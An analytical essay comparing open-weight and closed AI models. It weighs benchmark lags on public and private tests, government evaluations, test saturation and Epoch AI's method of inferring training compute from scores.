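- The nine public ones are GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5, OTIS Mock AIME, GSM8K, MMLU, MMLU-Pro, Aider Polyglot, Terminal-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam.
- The eight private ones are FrontierMath, its harder Tier 4, WeirdML, SimpleBench, METR's time horizons, FictionLiveBench, ARC-AGI and ARC-AGI-2.

Ihle and colleagues measured the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to cross each score threshold, with thresholds usually set every 5 percentage points. This gave about 110 usable crossings. In 2026 the lag was roughly 4 to 6 months on the public tests and 8 to 10 months on the private ones. On both sets it was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. Counting only Chinese models among the open-weight ones made little difference from July 2024 onwards.

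These lags can be longer than the open-weight model's own distance behind the frontier, because a new model can cross several old thresholds at once. For example, Kimi K2.5 crossed a threshold on ARC-AGI-2 that a closed model had passed about ten months earlier. This counts as a ten-month lag, although K2.5 itself was less far behind. The 8 to 10 months are therefore not directly comparable to Epoch AI's four-month average. The difference between the two sets is more informative, because the same method produced both lags.

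Ihle and colleagues suggest that open-weight developers fail to remove all benchmark data from training, train towards the tests, or both. They conclude that public benchmarks understate the lag by almost a factor of two. They also speculate that the lag on real work is even longer, because training on benchmark-like tasks also improves scores on private benchmarks.

### Other explanations for the difference

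Hosting may be one reason the lag is longer on private tests than on public ones. Private testers do not want to send their questions to a model's developer, so Ihle, METR and Epoch AI run open-weight models through other companies that promise not to keep the data. Errors in those companies' software can make a model perform slightly worse than it should. This lengthens the lag mainly on private tests, so it exaggerates the difference.

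Some of the private tests are also only partly private. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI tests, sends its "semi-private" questions through commercial interfaces, so closed developers receive them directly, while questions for open-weight models go to outside hosts. If this access helped closed models, they crossed thresholds earlier than they otherwise would have, and the lag on private tests looks too long. On Humanity's Last Exam, a public test, every open-weight crossing comes from a score that Ihle and colleagues added from public or developer-reported results. If those scores were obtained with favourable settings, the lag on public tests looks too short, which would also widen the difference between the two lags.

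The effect of missing results is harder to judge. Many benchmarks cover more closed models than open-weight ones. An untested open-weight model may have crossed a threshold months before the one on record, and having more closed models gives them more chances to cross early by luck. Both effects lengthen the measured lag, but they widen the difference between private and public tests only if the imbalance is worse on private ones. That seems likely for recent models, because developers can publish their own results only on public tests. One reader noted that METR had last tested a Chinese model in November 2025. In another exchange, about a hypothetical official ARC-AGI-2 score for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the respondent accepted that such a score could add lags of five months as well as eight to nine, and that the shorter lags would lower the private average.

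To limit this problem, Ihle and colleagues rejected crossings where a missing model would probably have changed the estimated lag a lot. Claude Opus 4.7 made these judgements, and its written reasons are public. The researchers overruled it in several cases, always to accept a crossing it had rejected. Any resulting error could lie in either direction, because accepting more crossings lengthens the estimated lag if the missing models are mostly open-weight and shortens it if they are mostly closed.

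The most serious alternative explanation is that the two sets test different things. The public set is mostly school and university mathematics, factual knowledge and conventional programming. The private set has more puzzles, long texts and unfamiliar or lengthy tasks. If closed models are better at those, the lag on the private set would be longer even if nobody had trained towards public benchmarks. Ihle and colleagues compared categories and found the longest lag in reasoning, but all three reasoning tests are private, so their data cannot separate the two explanations.

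### The US government's evaluations

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, avoids some of these problems. It runs open-weight models on its own cloud servers and reproduces some of each developer's published scores to check that the model is working properly.

CAISI (2026) chose nine benchmarks before seeing any results, tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on them, and put it about eight months behind the frontier, level with GPT-5. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek had chosen and reported, the model looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

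CAISI's calculation resembles the ECI, but works with individual questions, gives every test the same slope and weights five fields equally. The individual scores show where V4-Pro fell behind:

| Test | Field | Questions | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | Semi-private | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench | Software | Private | 60% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | Public | 46% | 32% |
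| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | Public | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA Diamond | Science | Public | 91% | 90% |
| FrontierScience | Science | Public | 72% | 74% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | Public | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | Public | 94% | 96% |
| OTIS AIME 2025 | Mathematics | Public | 92% | 97% |

V4-Pro did badly on both tests that outsiders cannot download, as we would expect if its developer had targeted public benchmarks. But it was almost as far behind on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a public set of hacking challenges, although CAISI estimated that score from a sample of the tasks. The difference between the two-month and eight-month estimates of the lag therefore comes partly from the choice of subjects. ARC-AGI-2 had a fifth of the total weight because it was V4-Pro's only test of abstract reasoning.

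An earlier evaluation shows how much results can depend on the subject alone. CAISI (2025) tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model that Moonshot released in November 2025, and described none of the tests as held out. On SMT 2025, the model scored 93%, slightly above GPT-5, which was three months older. On CVE-Bench, a hacking test, it scored 51%, well below the 67% of Claude Opus 4, which was more than five months older. CAISI did not calculate an overall lag for K2 Thinking.

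PortBench and SWE-Bench Verified offer a fairer comparison because both test software engineering. Models rewrite command-line programs in another language for PortBench and fix reported bugs for SWE-Bench Verified. CAISI also ran both on GLM-5.2 for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Percentages near the top of a scale are hard to compare with those in the middle, so the table compares odds, the ratio of successes to failures. A value of 2 means that the closed model's odds were twice those of the open-weight model.

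| Open-weight model | Closed model | Odds ratio on SWE-Bench Verified (public) | Odds ratio on PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | 1.4 | 5.0 |

Both open-weight models trail GPT-5.5 by much more on the private PortBench than on the public SWE-Bench Verified, but GLM-5.2 trails Claude Opus 4.8 by the same amount on both. Comparing Opus 4.8 with GPT-5.5 in the same way would suggest that Anthropic had targeted SWE-Bench Verified, when Opus 4.8 may simply be better at fixing bugs than at rewriting programs. The open-weight models' PortBench scores also have margins of error of 4 to 5 percentage points. These results are consistent with some targeting by open-weight developers, but they could also be explained without it.

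CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and similar in hacking to Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Z.ai had placed the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding tests, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Test settings can explain part of such disagreements. For example, GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on mathematics when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends.

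CAISI's lags are close to those on the ECI. Under the strict matching rule, DeepSeek-V4-Pro also matches GPT-5 on the ECI, a lag of 8.5 months, and the lag for GLM-5.2 is 6.9 months. The ECI includes private or semi-private tests such as WeirdML and ARC-AGI, so training towards public benchmarks probably distorts it less than a purely public set.

CAISI has an interest in the outcome of its evaluations. When NIST, the agency that houses it, announced the first evaluation of DeepSeek models in 2025, the US commerce secretary said it proved that "American AI dominates". The fixed list of tests and the published scores make it harder for political pressure to affect the results, but the choice of tests and weights can still influence them.

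CAISI also tested Kimi K3 with AISI, its British counterpart. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking and gives no lag in months. On 41 flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome, K3 never gained full control over what the program executed, while the strongest closed models did so on an average of 20. On AISI's 32-step simulated network attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest closed models and 11 for GLM-5.2. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

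The browser flaws come from ExploitBench, a public benchmark, so a public test can still expose a large gap. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, K3's results support the allegation that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's models. Distillation could produce a difference between public and private benchmark scores without anyone targeting the public benchmarks, if a model learned from its teacher how to answer familiar kinds of question but not new ones.

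### Other tests that are hard to target

Few developers are likely to train a model specifically to check furniture assembly. Epoch AI's Aiden Ament and Greg Burnham tested whether models could find the mistakes in 60 photographs of three pieces of IKEA furniture being assembled. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and Epoch AI put open-weight models about seven months behind. An automatically written brief from the Chinese site DoNews (2026) identifies the open-weight model in the comparison as Kimi K3.

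With 60 photographs, a score near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The frontier rose by about 5 points a month, so sampling error alone could change the lag by two and a half months in either direction. The seven-month lag falls between the public lag of 4 to 6 months and the private lag of 8 to 10, but the test cannot reliably distinguish it from either. The test also measures only vision, where open-weight models may be particularly weak.

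AISI's own hacking tests gave a lag of 4 to 7 months in 2026. AISI thinks its setup slightly underestimates open-weight models because it did not try to maximise their performance, so the true lag may be shorter. AISI's lag had shortened since 2025, whereas Ihle and colleagues found that lags on private tests had been growing since January 2025.

The strongest evidence against the idea that open-weight models generally do relatively worse on private tests comes from AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis's private test of office work. Its realistic tasks include thousands of input files and require models to produce spreadsheets, presentations and designs. In July 2026 Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 scored 1543, behind only Claude Fable 5 at 1574. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1347, although it was comparable to K3 on Artificial Analysis's general Intelligence Index. K3's predecessor, Kimi K2.6, had scored only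 816, so one new model can quickly change the apparent lag on a private test.

### Targeting by closed developers

Closed developers also have reasons to train towards benchmarks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) compares the practice to teaching a school student to pass a standardised exam, and says it happens to AI models in general. If targeting raises every model's score by the same amount, an open-weight model still matches the same closed model, so its score lag stays the same. The b in the formula must therefore be the open-weight developer's targeting minus the closed developer's.

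Comparing the open-weight lag on public benchmarks with the lag on private ones already accounts for closed developers' own training towards public benchmarks, because both lags are measured between open and closed models. If closed developers targeted public benchmarks as much as open developers do, their models' scores would drop by a similar amount on private ones, and the two lags would be about equal.

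Ihle and colleagues expect closed developers to focus less on benchmarks because they have more varied data and more business customers to learn from. This argument about incentives is plausible, but closed developers also use published scores to compete for customers. How heavily developers train for a benchmark can also change over time. If closed developers have only recently begun to train heavily for a test, an open-weight model trained the same way will match an older closed model's score too easily, even though open and closed developers now train for the test alike.

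### Estimating b

In the formula, the lag on a targeted public test is (R − d − b) ÷ (g + h). On a private test that nobody has targeted, b is zero and the lag is (R − d) ÷ (g + h). Subtracting one from the other removes R and d:

b = (private lag − public lag) × (g + h)

Both lags are in years. The midpoints found by Ihle and colleagues are 5 and 9 months, a difference of four months. The ends of their ranges allow anything from two to six. With frontier compute growing fivefold a year, b depends on the yearly efficiency gain as follows, with the equivalent increase in compute in brackets:

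| Private lag minus public lag | Efficiency gain of 1.57 times a year | 3 times a year | 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0.15 (1.4 times) | 0.20 (1.6 times) | 0.28 (1.9 times) |
| 4 months | 0.30 (2.0 times) | 0.39 (2.5 times) | 0.57 (3.7 times) |
| 6 months | 0.45 (2.8 times) | 0.59 (3.9 times) | 0.85 (7.1 times) |

The ECI gives a rough check on b that does not use g or h. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier gains 14 ECI points a year, or about 4.7 points in four months. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 9 points, b is 4.7/9, or 0.52 orders of magnitude, which is about 3.3 times the compute.

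CAISI's two software tests give another estimate. On CAISI's scale, 400 points equal a tenfold increase in the odds of success. GPT-5.5 came out 8.5 months after GPT-5 and scored 460 points above DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was about level with GPT-5, so the frontier was rising by about 54 points a month. At that rate, the extra gap on PortBench equals about one month for V4-Pro against Claude Opus 4.6 and three and a half months against GPT-5.5. For GLM-5.2, it equals zero months against Claude Opus 4.8 and about four months against GPT-5.5. If efficiency triples each year, b is between 0 and 0.4.

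The formula assumes that d is the same for both sets of tests, so it counts any real weakness in the subjects the private tests cover as targeting. Hosting problems, leaked private questions and developer-reported scores also inflate the estimate. But if practice environments for puzzles or coding tasks raise scores on public and private tests alike, the subtraction removes that effect, and b is too low as a measure of how far benchmarks overstate general ability.

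A reasonable central value is about 0.2, with anything from 0 to 0.6 plausible. The central value is half of what the study's midpoints imply at a threefold efficiency gain. It is set lower because most of the known problems exaggerate the difference, and the independent tests show a smaller or less consistent one.

For Kimi K2.5, a b of 0.2 would reduce its estimated efficiency advantage over GPT-5 from 4.3 times to 2.7 times, and a b of 0.6 would remove almost all of it. Targeting could therefore explain much of this apparent advantage, but it explains far less of the difference between the two lags. Correcting for a b of 0.2 would lengthen K2.5's score lag from about seven months to nine, or by less if the private tests in the ECI already correct for some targeting. Even adding six months to the upper estimate of the score lag, nine months, gives 15 months, which is less than half of the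 model's compute lag.

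## Tests near their ceiling and the move to newer tests

An old test can make an open-weight model look as good as the best closed model even if nobody trained a model specifically for that test. Once the leading models answer nearly every question correctly, a more capable model has almost no room to score higher.

In the ECI's equation, each additional point of capability raises a score by α × S × (1 − S), where S is the score and α is the benchmark's slope. S × (1 − S) is 0.25 at 50% and 0.0475 at 95%, so the same improvement in capability adds about a fifth as much to a score of 95% as to a score of 50%, and about a twenty-fifth as much to a score of 99%.

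Suppose an open-weight model has an ECI of 150 and a closed model has 158. That eight-point gap is the average Epoch AI found in early 2026, and equals about seven months of progress at the frontier's current pace. The table shows the two models' expected scores on four invented tests that differ only in difficulty. Each test has a slope of 0.2, roughly the slope implied by figures in the forum post *A benchmark is a sensor* for FrontierMath Tier 4, a very hard mathematics test.

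| Difficulty of the test | Open-weight model | Closed model | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 98.2% | 99.6% | 1.4 |
| 142 | 83.2% | 96.1% | 12.9 |
| 154 | 31.0% | 69.0% | 38.0 |
| 178 | 0.4% | 1.8% | 1.4 |

Random error also shrinks near the ceiling, but more slowly than the gap does. If each test has 200 questions, the 95% margin of error for the gap is about 2 points on the easiest test, which is larger than the gap. On the test with a difficulty of 154, it is about 9 points, or a quarter of the gap. To separate models equally well, a test on which they score 95% needs about five times as many questions as one on which they score 50%.

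Scores on GPQA Diamond have moved towards the ceiling in this way. At the end of 2024, OpenAI's o1 beat Phi-4, the best downloadable model in Epoch AI's comparison, by 20 points. In 2026 CAISI measured Claude Opus 4.6 at 91% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 90%. A point near 90% represents almost three times as much capability as a point near 50%, so the curve alone cannot explain why the gap fell from 20 points to one. Open-weight models must also have improved faster than closed ones on such questions, whether through general progress or benchmark targeting.

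Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, compared the gap between the best and fifth-best scores on 60 text benchmarks with the expected random error, and rated 29 of the benchmarks as highly saturated. That count depends on their cautious choice to treat each test as if it had only the square root of its actual number of questions, so a 400-question test counts as 20. With scores around 90%, a gap of almost 6 points between the best and fifth-best models would then count as high saturation, although 400 questions are enough to tell those models apart. When they used the full number of questions, the benchmarks stayed in a similar order but only 18% kept the same rating. The private tests in the sample were about as saturated as the public ones. There were only four private tests, but models can get better at answering questions even when the questions are secret.

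### What the ceiling does to a lag in months

Direct matching depends only on which models scored higher, and the S-shaped curve never changes their order, so a smaller gap in points does not by itself shorten the lag. The lag estimate becomes unreliable when random error hides the order, or when closed models reach the maximum score and later ones cannot exceed it.

The estimated lag can then be too short or too long, depending on the matching rule. Suppose a closed model first scored 100% on a test in January 2025 and an open-weight model did so in January 2026. Under a rule that accepts ties, such as Epoch AI's 5% rule, the lag is zero, because no newer closed model is significantly better. The comparison misses all the progress closed developers made during 2025. Under the strict rule, the lag is 12 months, even if the open-weight model is as capable as a closed model from late 2025.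 On the ECI, the same two rules gave averages only two months apart.

Some hacking tests have already reached this point. Anthropic ran 35 challenges from Cybench, a public benchmark, and reported that Claude Mythos Preview solved every challenge in all ten attempts. Any later model, open or closed, can at best match that score.

Models also reach a test's ceiling sooner than they used to. Going from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI takes a gain of about 13 ECI points. At the 6 points per year that Epoch AI measured for non-reasoning models, that gain would take the frontier more than two years. At the current 14 points per year, it takes 11 months.

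### Tests that are too hard

The gap in the last row of the table is as small as in the first. On a test that nearly every model fails, an open-weight model can look close to the frontier because both it and the frontier models score low.

Matching is also unreliable there. If an open-weight model scores zero, every closed model tested scored at least as high, so the score sets no upper limit on the lag. If it solves one or two problems, which closed model it matches depends largely on luck. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes GPT-5 Pro solving six of the 48 problems in each of two runs, with only four solved in both. With the slope and difficulty implied by *A benchmark is a sensor*, solving two problems instead of one raises a model's estimated ECI by about 3.5 points, or three months of frontier progress.

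Multiple-choice tests have a higher floor because models can get some answers right by guessing. Epoch AI measured both Llama 2 70B and the much newer Llama 3.1 8B at 25% on GPQA Diamond, the score expected from random guessing.

Scoring old models on new tests can distort a long history of the lag through floor effects. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) applied the 2026 version of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index to 324 open models. The index ranked Solar Mini, a small model, as the best open model of early 2024, ahead of the stronger Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 2 70B. yaroslavvb removed Solar Mini by hand.

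The remaining results show the lag falling from a peak of 9.8 months, for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, to about 2 to 3.5 months in 2026. The peak depends heavily on the index. yaroslavvb matched V3 to Claude 3 Opus, from March 2024. On the ECI, V3 scored 133, above Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130, so its match is o1-mini, from September 2024. That makes V3's lag only 3.5 months, so by this measure the lag hardly fell. Another forum post, *How far do open weights trail the frontier?*, also found that the curve changed noticeably with the ECI, and suggested that the simpler index did not correct for the S-shaped curve.

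### Three periods with separate tests

SemiAnalysis dealt with both problems by giving each period its own tests:

- For early scaling (2022–2024), it used GSM8K, HumanEval, TriviaQA and MMLU-Pro, which cover school mathematics, short programs and factual knowledge.
- For reasoning (2024–2025), the tests included the AIME mathematics competition and Humanity's Last Exam.
- For the agentic period, which began in 2025, it used Terminal-Bench 2.1, BrowseComp-Plus, τ³-banking and DeepSWE. On these, models carry out long tasks such as software engineering and web research.

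It ran most of the tests itself. Its composite score scales each test so that the best result is 100, then averages the tests. A gap of 10 percentage points on one test becomes 11 points if the best model scored 90%, but 25 if the best model scored 40%. The starting gaps, 35.8 points in the first period and 12.1 in the second, are therefore not comparable.

Its main result is how long open-weight models took to match the closed model that started each period. The table's first entry counts from GPT-3.5 Turbo's release in March 2023.

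| Period | Starting closed model | First open-weight model to match it | Catch-up time | Average time between closed releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | About 17 months | 213 days |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 8.5 months | 120 days |
| Agentic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months | 51 days |

The catch-up time roughly halves from each period to the next. But there are only three periods, so the trend rests on two ratios, and both depend on choices SemiAnalysis made.

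SemiAnalysis started the agentic period with Opus 4.5 because most experts saw that model's reliability as the beginning of the period. GPT-5.2 came out less than three weeks later and scored higher on the chosen tests. Open-weight models needed six months to match GPT-5.2, well over half of 8.5 months.

The lag for the second period is even more sensitive to which models are matched. On the ECI, the original DeepSeek-R1 passed o1-preview in January 2025, a little over four months after o1-preview's release. If R1 is the right match for o1-preview, open-weight models took longer to catch up in the agentic period than in the reasoning period.

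The first catch-up time may be too long. Llama 3.1 405B scored 86 on the composite, ten points more than GPT-3.5 Turbo, so an earlier open-weight model could have already passed GPT-3.5 Turbo. Epoch AI measured Llama 3 70B, from April 2024, at 38% on GPQA Diamond and a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo at 30%. Both scores are near the guessing level and the difference is within the margin of error, so this is only weak evidence that Llama 3 70B was ahead. With all three substitutions, the catch-up times would be about 14, 4 and 6 months.

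The early period is also an unusual starting point for a trend because closed developers' scores were rising slowly. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GPT-4 led the ECI for roughly a year, while no later model has led for much more than three months. Frontier scores have since risen more than twice as fast, which could halve the catch-up time from the first period to the second even if open-weight models stayed equally far behind in capability. The faster pace cannot explain the second halving, because it covers both later periods.

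The catch-up time did not shrink overall when measured in closed-model releases. Dividing it by the average time between releases gives 2.4 releases in the first period, 2.2 in the second and 2.9 in the third.

### Each new period reopens the gap

SemiAnalysis starts each period when a closed developer has just moved ahead and chooses tests of the new ability, so the gap is large at the start by design. A model can match the first model of a period and still trail the frontier. When Kimi K2.6 overtook Opus 4.5, its composite score was 56.3, so on average it reached only a little over half of the period's best result on each test.

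Lambert (2026) estimates in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that the focus of testing changes every 12 to 18 months. Closed developers are now moving into work such as accounting, law and healthcare, where there is little public evidence about open-weight models. Lambert also describes a market in which leading American developers pay very high prices for new training environments, and developers close behind them buy the same environments later at a steep discount. This would produce the pattern SemiAnalysis found, in which open-weight models keep catching up on the previous period's tests while closed models move ahead on new ones.

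Other studies support the length of the latest catch-up time better than they support the trend. AISI and Epoch AI found lags of similar length in hacking, but the lag measured in *How far behind are open models?* has grown since January 2025.

The tests can even reverse the order of two models. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's agentic composite, but the firm's staff preferred Fable for daily work. They attributed this partly to Anthropic's better products, such as Claude Code, and largely to the difference between benchmarks and real work. scaling01 counted 35 benchmarks in Moonshot's own announcement, and K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of them. Four tests picked at random from those 35 would include at least two K3 wins about 42% of the time, so a composite of four tests could easily put either model first.

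### How far an index of many tests solves the problem

The ECI keeps the old tests and adds harder ones. Two models that both score 99% on an old test can still have very different ECI scores if a harder test separates them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* called the index "saturation-proof" for this reason. The description is fair for older models, since there are tests both easier and harder than their level. For the newest models, it holds only if someone has built hard enough tests.

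Mistakes in a test also limit the correction. If 3% of the answers in a test's key are wrong, a perfect model scores about 97%. The ECI's equation converts that score into a particular level of capability, although any model above that level would get the same score.

The difficulty of new tests is hard to estimate. Ho and colleagues found that few models do well on the newest tests, so most of the data come from the flat lower part of the curve. The difficulty estimates are therefore uncertain and probably too high. A closed model with results on such a test may then be rated too highly, which would lengthen the measured lag of an open-weight model that was not tested on it.

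More tests help only if their difficulty suits the model being tested. Anthropic built its own version of the ECI from about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made the model's score uncertain. Anthropic named the choice of benchmarks as its greatest source of doubt.

METR's time horizons have the same problem. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 could reliably do all but about a dozen of METR's tasks. Its estimated time horizon was 12 hours, but the confidence interval extended to 60 hours. If a doubling of the time horizon equals about 5 ECI points, as it did when Epoch AI launched the index, the gap between 12 and 60 hours is almost 12 points, or ten months of frontier progress.

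Epoch AI's data from May 2026 show a similar pattern. GPT-5.5 had an ECI of 158.2, with an interval from 155.4 to 165.8, so its true level could be much higher than the estimate but not much lower. Kimi K2.6's interval was just as lopsided. Part of the error cancels when an analyst compares the two models within the same random samples. The remaining error matters most for the model furthest ahead, because the measured lag is too short if no test is hard enough to show that model's full lead.

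By September the intervals had narrowed, partly because Epoch AI had changed its statistical method. Kimi K3's interval was still 5 points wide, compared with less than 3 for Kimi K2.5, so K2.5's score lag of six to nine months is more reliable than any lag for the models released since.

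## When closed-model compute is inferred from scores

The compute lag and the score lag are separate measurements only if the compute figures come from something other than scores. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not disclose enough about the closed models GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro for anyone to calculate their training compute, so Epoch AI imputed it, meaning that it estimated the compute from the models' benchmark results. Imputed figures are good enough for some purposes, but when they are used to compare the efficiency of closed and open-weight developers, the imputation method partly determines the answer.

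### How Epoch AI imputes compute

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the documentation for its database, and its list of models trained with more than 1e25 FLOP describe the procedure:

1. Collect benchmark scores for models with known training compute, such as Llama 3 and Nemotron-4, and for the closed models in question.
2. For each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve to the known models' scores, with training compute on the horizontal axis.
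3. Find the point on each curve that matches a closed model's score, and read off the compute.
4. Take the median of these results across all the benchmarks.
5. Cross-validate the method by leaving out some known models, imputing their compute and comparing the results with the true figures.
6. Combine the result with any other evidence, such as how many chips the developer had.

Newer models tend to score higher for the same compute, so when Epoch AI imputed training compute for the leading models of 2024, it fitted the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It did not impute compute for reasoning models such as o1, because their scores may depend on training compute differently.

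In 2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed had passed 1e25 FLOP. Seven of the estimates came mainly from imputation, and all seven models are closed:

| Model | Imputed training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.6e25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.6e25 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.2e25 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6e25 |
| GLM-4-Plus | 3.6e25 |
| GPT-4o | 3.8e25 |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4e25 |

Scores also contributed to the estimates for Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Mistral Large 2.

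Epoch AI warns against using imputed compute figures to analyze how benchmarks relate to compute, because the figures already depend on benchmark scores. Researchers can filter them out with the database field "Training compute estimation method". Epoch AI followed this rule in its own study of compute and GPQA Diamond scores, where the data leave GPT-4o's compute blank with the note "Not known".

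### Why the comparison becomes circular

A straight line is simpler than an S-shaped curve and has the same problem. Suppose an analyst fits this line to the models with known compute:

S = a × log C + k

S is the score in percent, C is training compute, and a is the number of points gained for each tenfold increase in compute. The constant k sets the height of the line and depends on how efficient the known models' developers were, since more efficient developers get higher scores from the same compute.

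The analyst knows the closed model's score but not its compute, so the line has to supply the compute:

log C_inferred = (S_closed − k) ÷ a

The open-weight model's compute is known. Its score may lie above or below the line by some deviation, δ_open, which gives:

log C_open = (S_open − δ_open − k) ÷ a

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes k and leaves the inferred compute gap:

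log (C_inferred ÷ C_open) = (S_closed − S_open + δ_open) ÷ a

Nothing on the right-hand side depends on how efficient the closed developer really was. The true gap has one more term, the closed model's own deviation from the line:

log (C_closed ÷ C_open) = (S_closed − S_open + δ_open − δ_closed) ÷ a

Imputation sets δ_closed to zero. This amounts to assuming that the closed developer was exactly as efficient as the developers of the known models.

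For example, suppose a is 12 points, roughly the slope on GPQA Diamond, the closed model scores 80, and an open-weight model exactly on the line scores 74. The inferred gap is 6 ÷ 12, or half an order of magnitude, so the closed model seems to have used about 3.2 times as much compute. The result is the same whatever the closed developer actually used:

| True compute gap | Inferred gap | Open-weight developer's true efficiency | Efficiency the analyst would find |
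|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 times | A third of the closed developer's | Equal |
| 3.2 times | 3.2 times | Equal | Equal |
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 3.2 times the closed developer's | Equal |
| 32 times | 3.2 times | 10 times the closed developer's | Equal |

If frontier compute grows fivefold a year, a true tenfold gap in compute corresponds to a lag of 17 months. The gap inferred from scores would imply a lag of only about nine months.

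Imputation therefore makes the two lags look more alike than they are. In the formula for the lags, the true compute gap is R. If the known models are as efficient as the open-weight model and target benchmarks as heavily, the imputed gap is R − d − b, which also determines the score lag. The two lags would then differ only by the efficiency gains that all developers share, and an analyst might conclude that open-weight developers had no advantage.

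In Epoch AI's cross-validation, imputation put the training compute of DeepSeek-V2, an open-weight model, at 4.6e24 FLOP, when the actual figure was 1.0e24. The model scored better for its compute than the others used in the fit, so its efficiency showed up as extra compute in the estimate. The error is visible only because DeepSeek published the model's parameter and training-token counts. If DeepSeek-V2 had been closed, it would have looked like a model of ordinary efficiency trained with almost five times as much compute.

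### How score errors become compute errors

In cross-validation, Epoch AI's imputed compute figures were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for Qwen2 was close, at 3.4e24 FLOP compared with the true figure of 3.0e24. When Epoch AI left out the whole Llama 3 family, its estimate was about three times too high for the 70-billion-parameter version and half the true figure for the smallest version.

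All the models in this test are open-weight, so the factor of 2.2 measures how well the compute of some open-weight models can be predicted from others. It could be larger for closed models if their developers use different data or methods.

Benchmark targeting biases the inferred compute in a direction that depends on which developers did it. Suppose it raises the known models' scores by 3 points but not the closed model's. The line is then 3 points too high. If a is 12 points per order of magnitude, the closed model's inferred compute is too low by a quarter of an order of magnitude, a factor of about 1.8, and a true tenfold gap would look like 5.6-fold. If only the closed developer targeted the benchmark, its inferred compute would be too high instead.

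Errors in the inferred compute grow quickly near a test's maximum score, where the curve of score against compute is almost flat. The table is based on an S-shaped curve that rises 12 points per tenfold increase in compute at its midpoint, and on a model whose measured score is 2 points too high.

| True score | Inferred compute is too high by |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 times |
| 90% | 3.2 times |
| 95% | 13 times |

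Taking the median across benchmarks prevents one saturated test from deciding the result. It does not help if most of the tests are saturated.

Even without these problems, compute predicts scores only loosely. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) fitted curves to older models' scores and tested them on newer models, using 38 models and six benchmarks. Predictions from training compute were typically off by about 10 percentage points. At 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, a 10-point error in a score would make the inferred compute about seven times too high or too low. Using several benchmarks reduces the error, but it helps less when a model's scores are all unusually high or all unusually low for its compute.

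A curve fitted to older models also overestimates the compute of newer ones. If efficiency triples each year, the estimate for a model released a year later is about three times too high. Epoch AI therefore declined to impute a figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which Google released later than most of the other models.

### DeepSeek-R1 and o1

DeepSeek-R1 is a well-known example of an open-weight model apparently matching a closed one, OpenAI's o1, with much less compute. In an April 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho compares an estimate of 4e24 FLOP for R1 with a speculative 4e25 for o1. The o1 figure depends on the assumptions that OpenAI built the model on GPT-4o and that the extra training took relatively little compute.

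*Compute-intensive models*, a public copy of Epoch AI's data, lists 3.8e25 FLOP for GPT-4o with the note "Training compute estimated from benchmark scores." Ho does not give the GPT-4o figure behind the o1 estimate, but it is very probably the same number, since 3.8e25 rounds to 4e25.

GPT-4o's estimated training compute is also the same as that of Llama 3.1 405B, one of the models with known compute in Epoch AI's cross-validation. The two models have almost identical ECI scores, 129.3 for GPT-4o's August 2024 version and 129.1 for Llama, so estimating compute from scores should give similar results for both.

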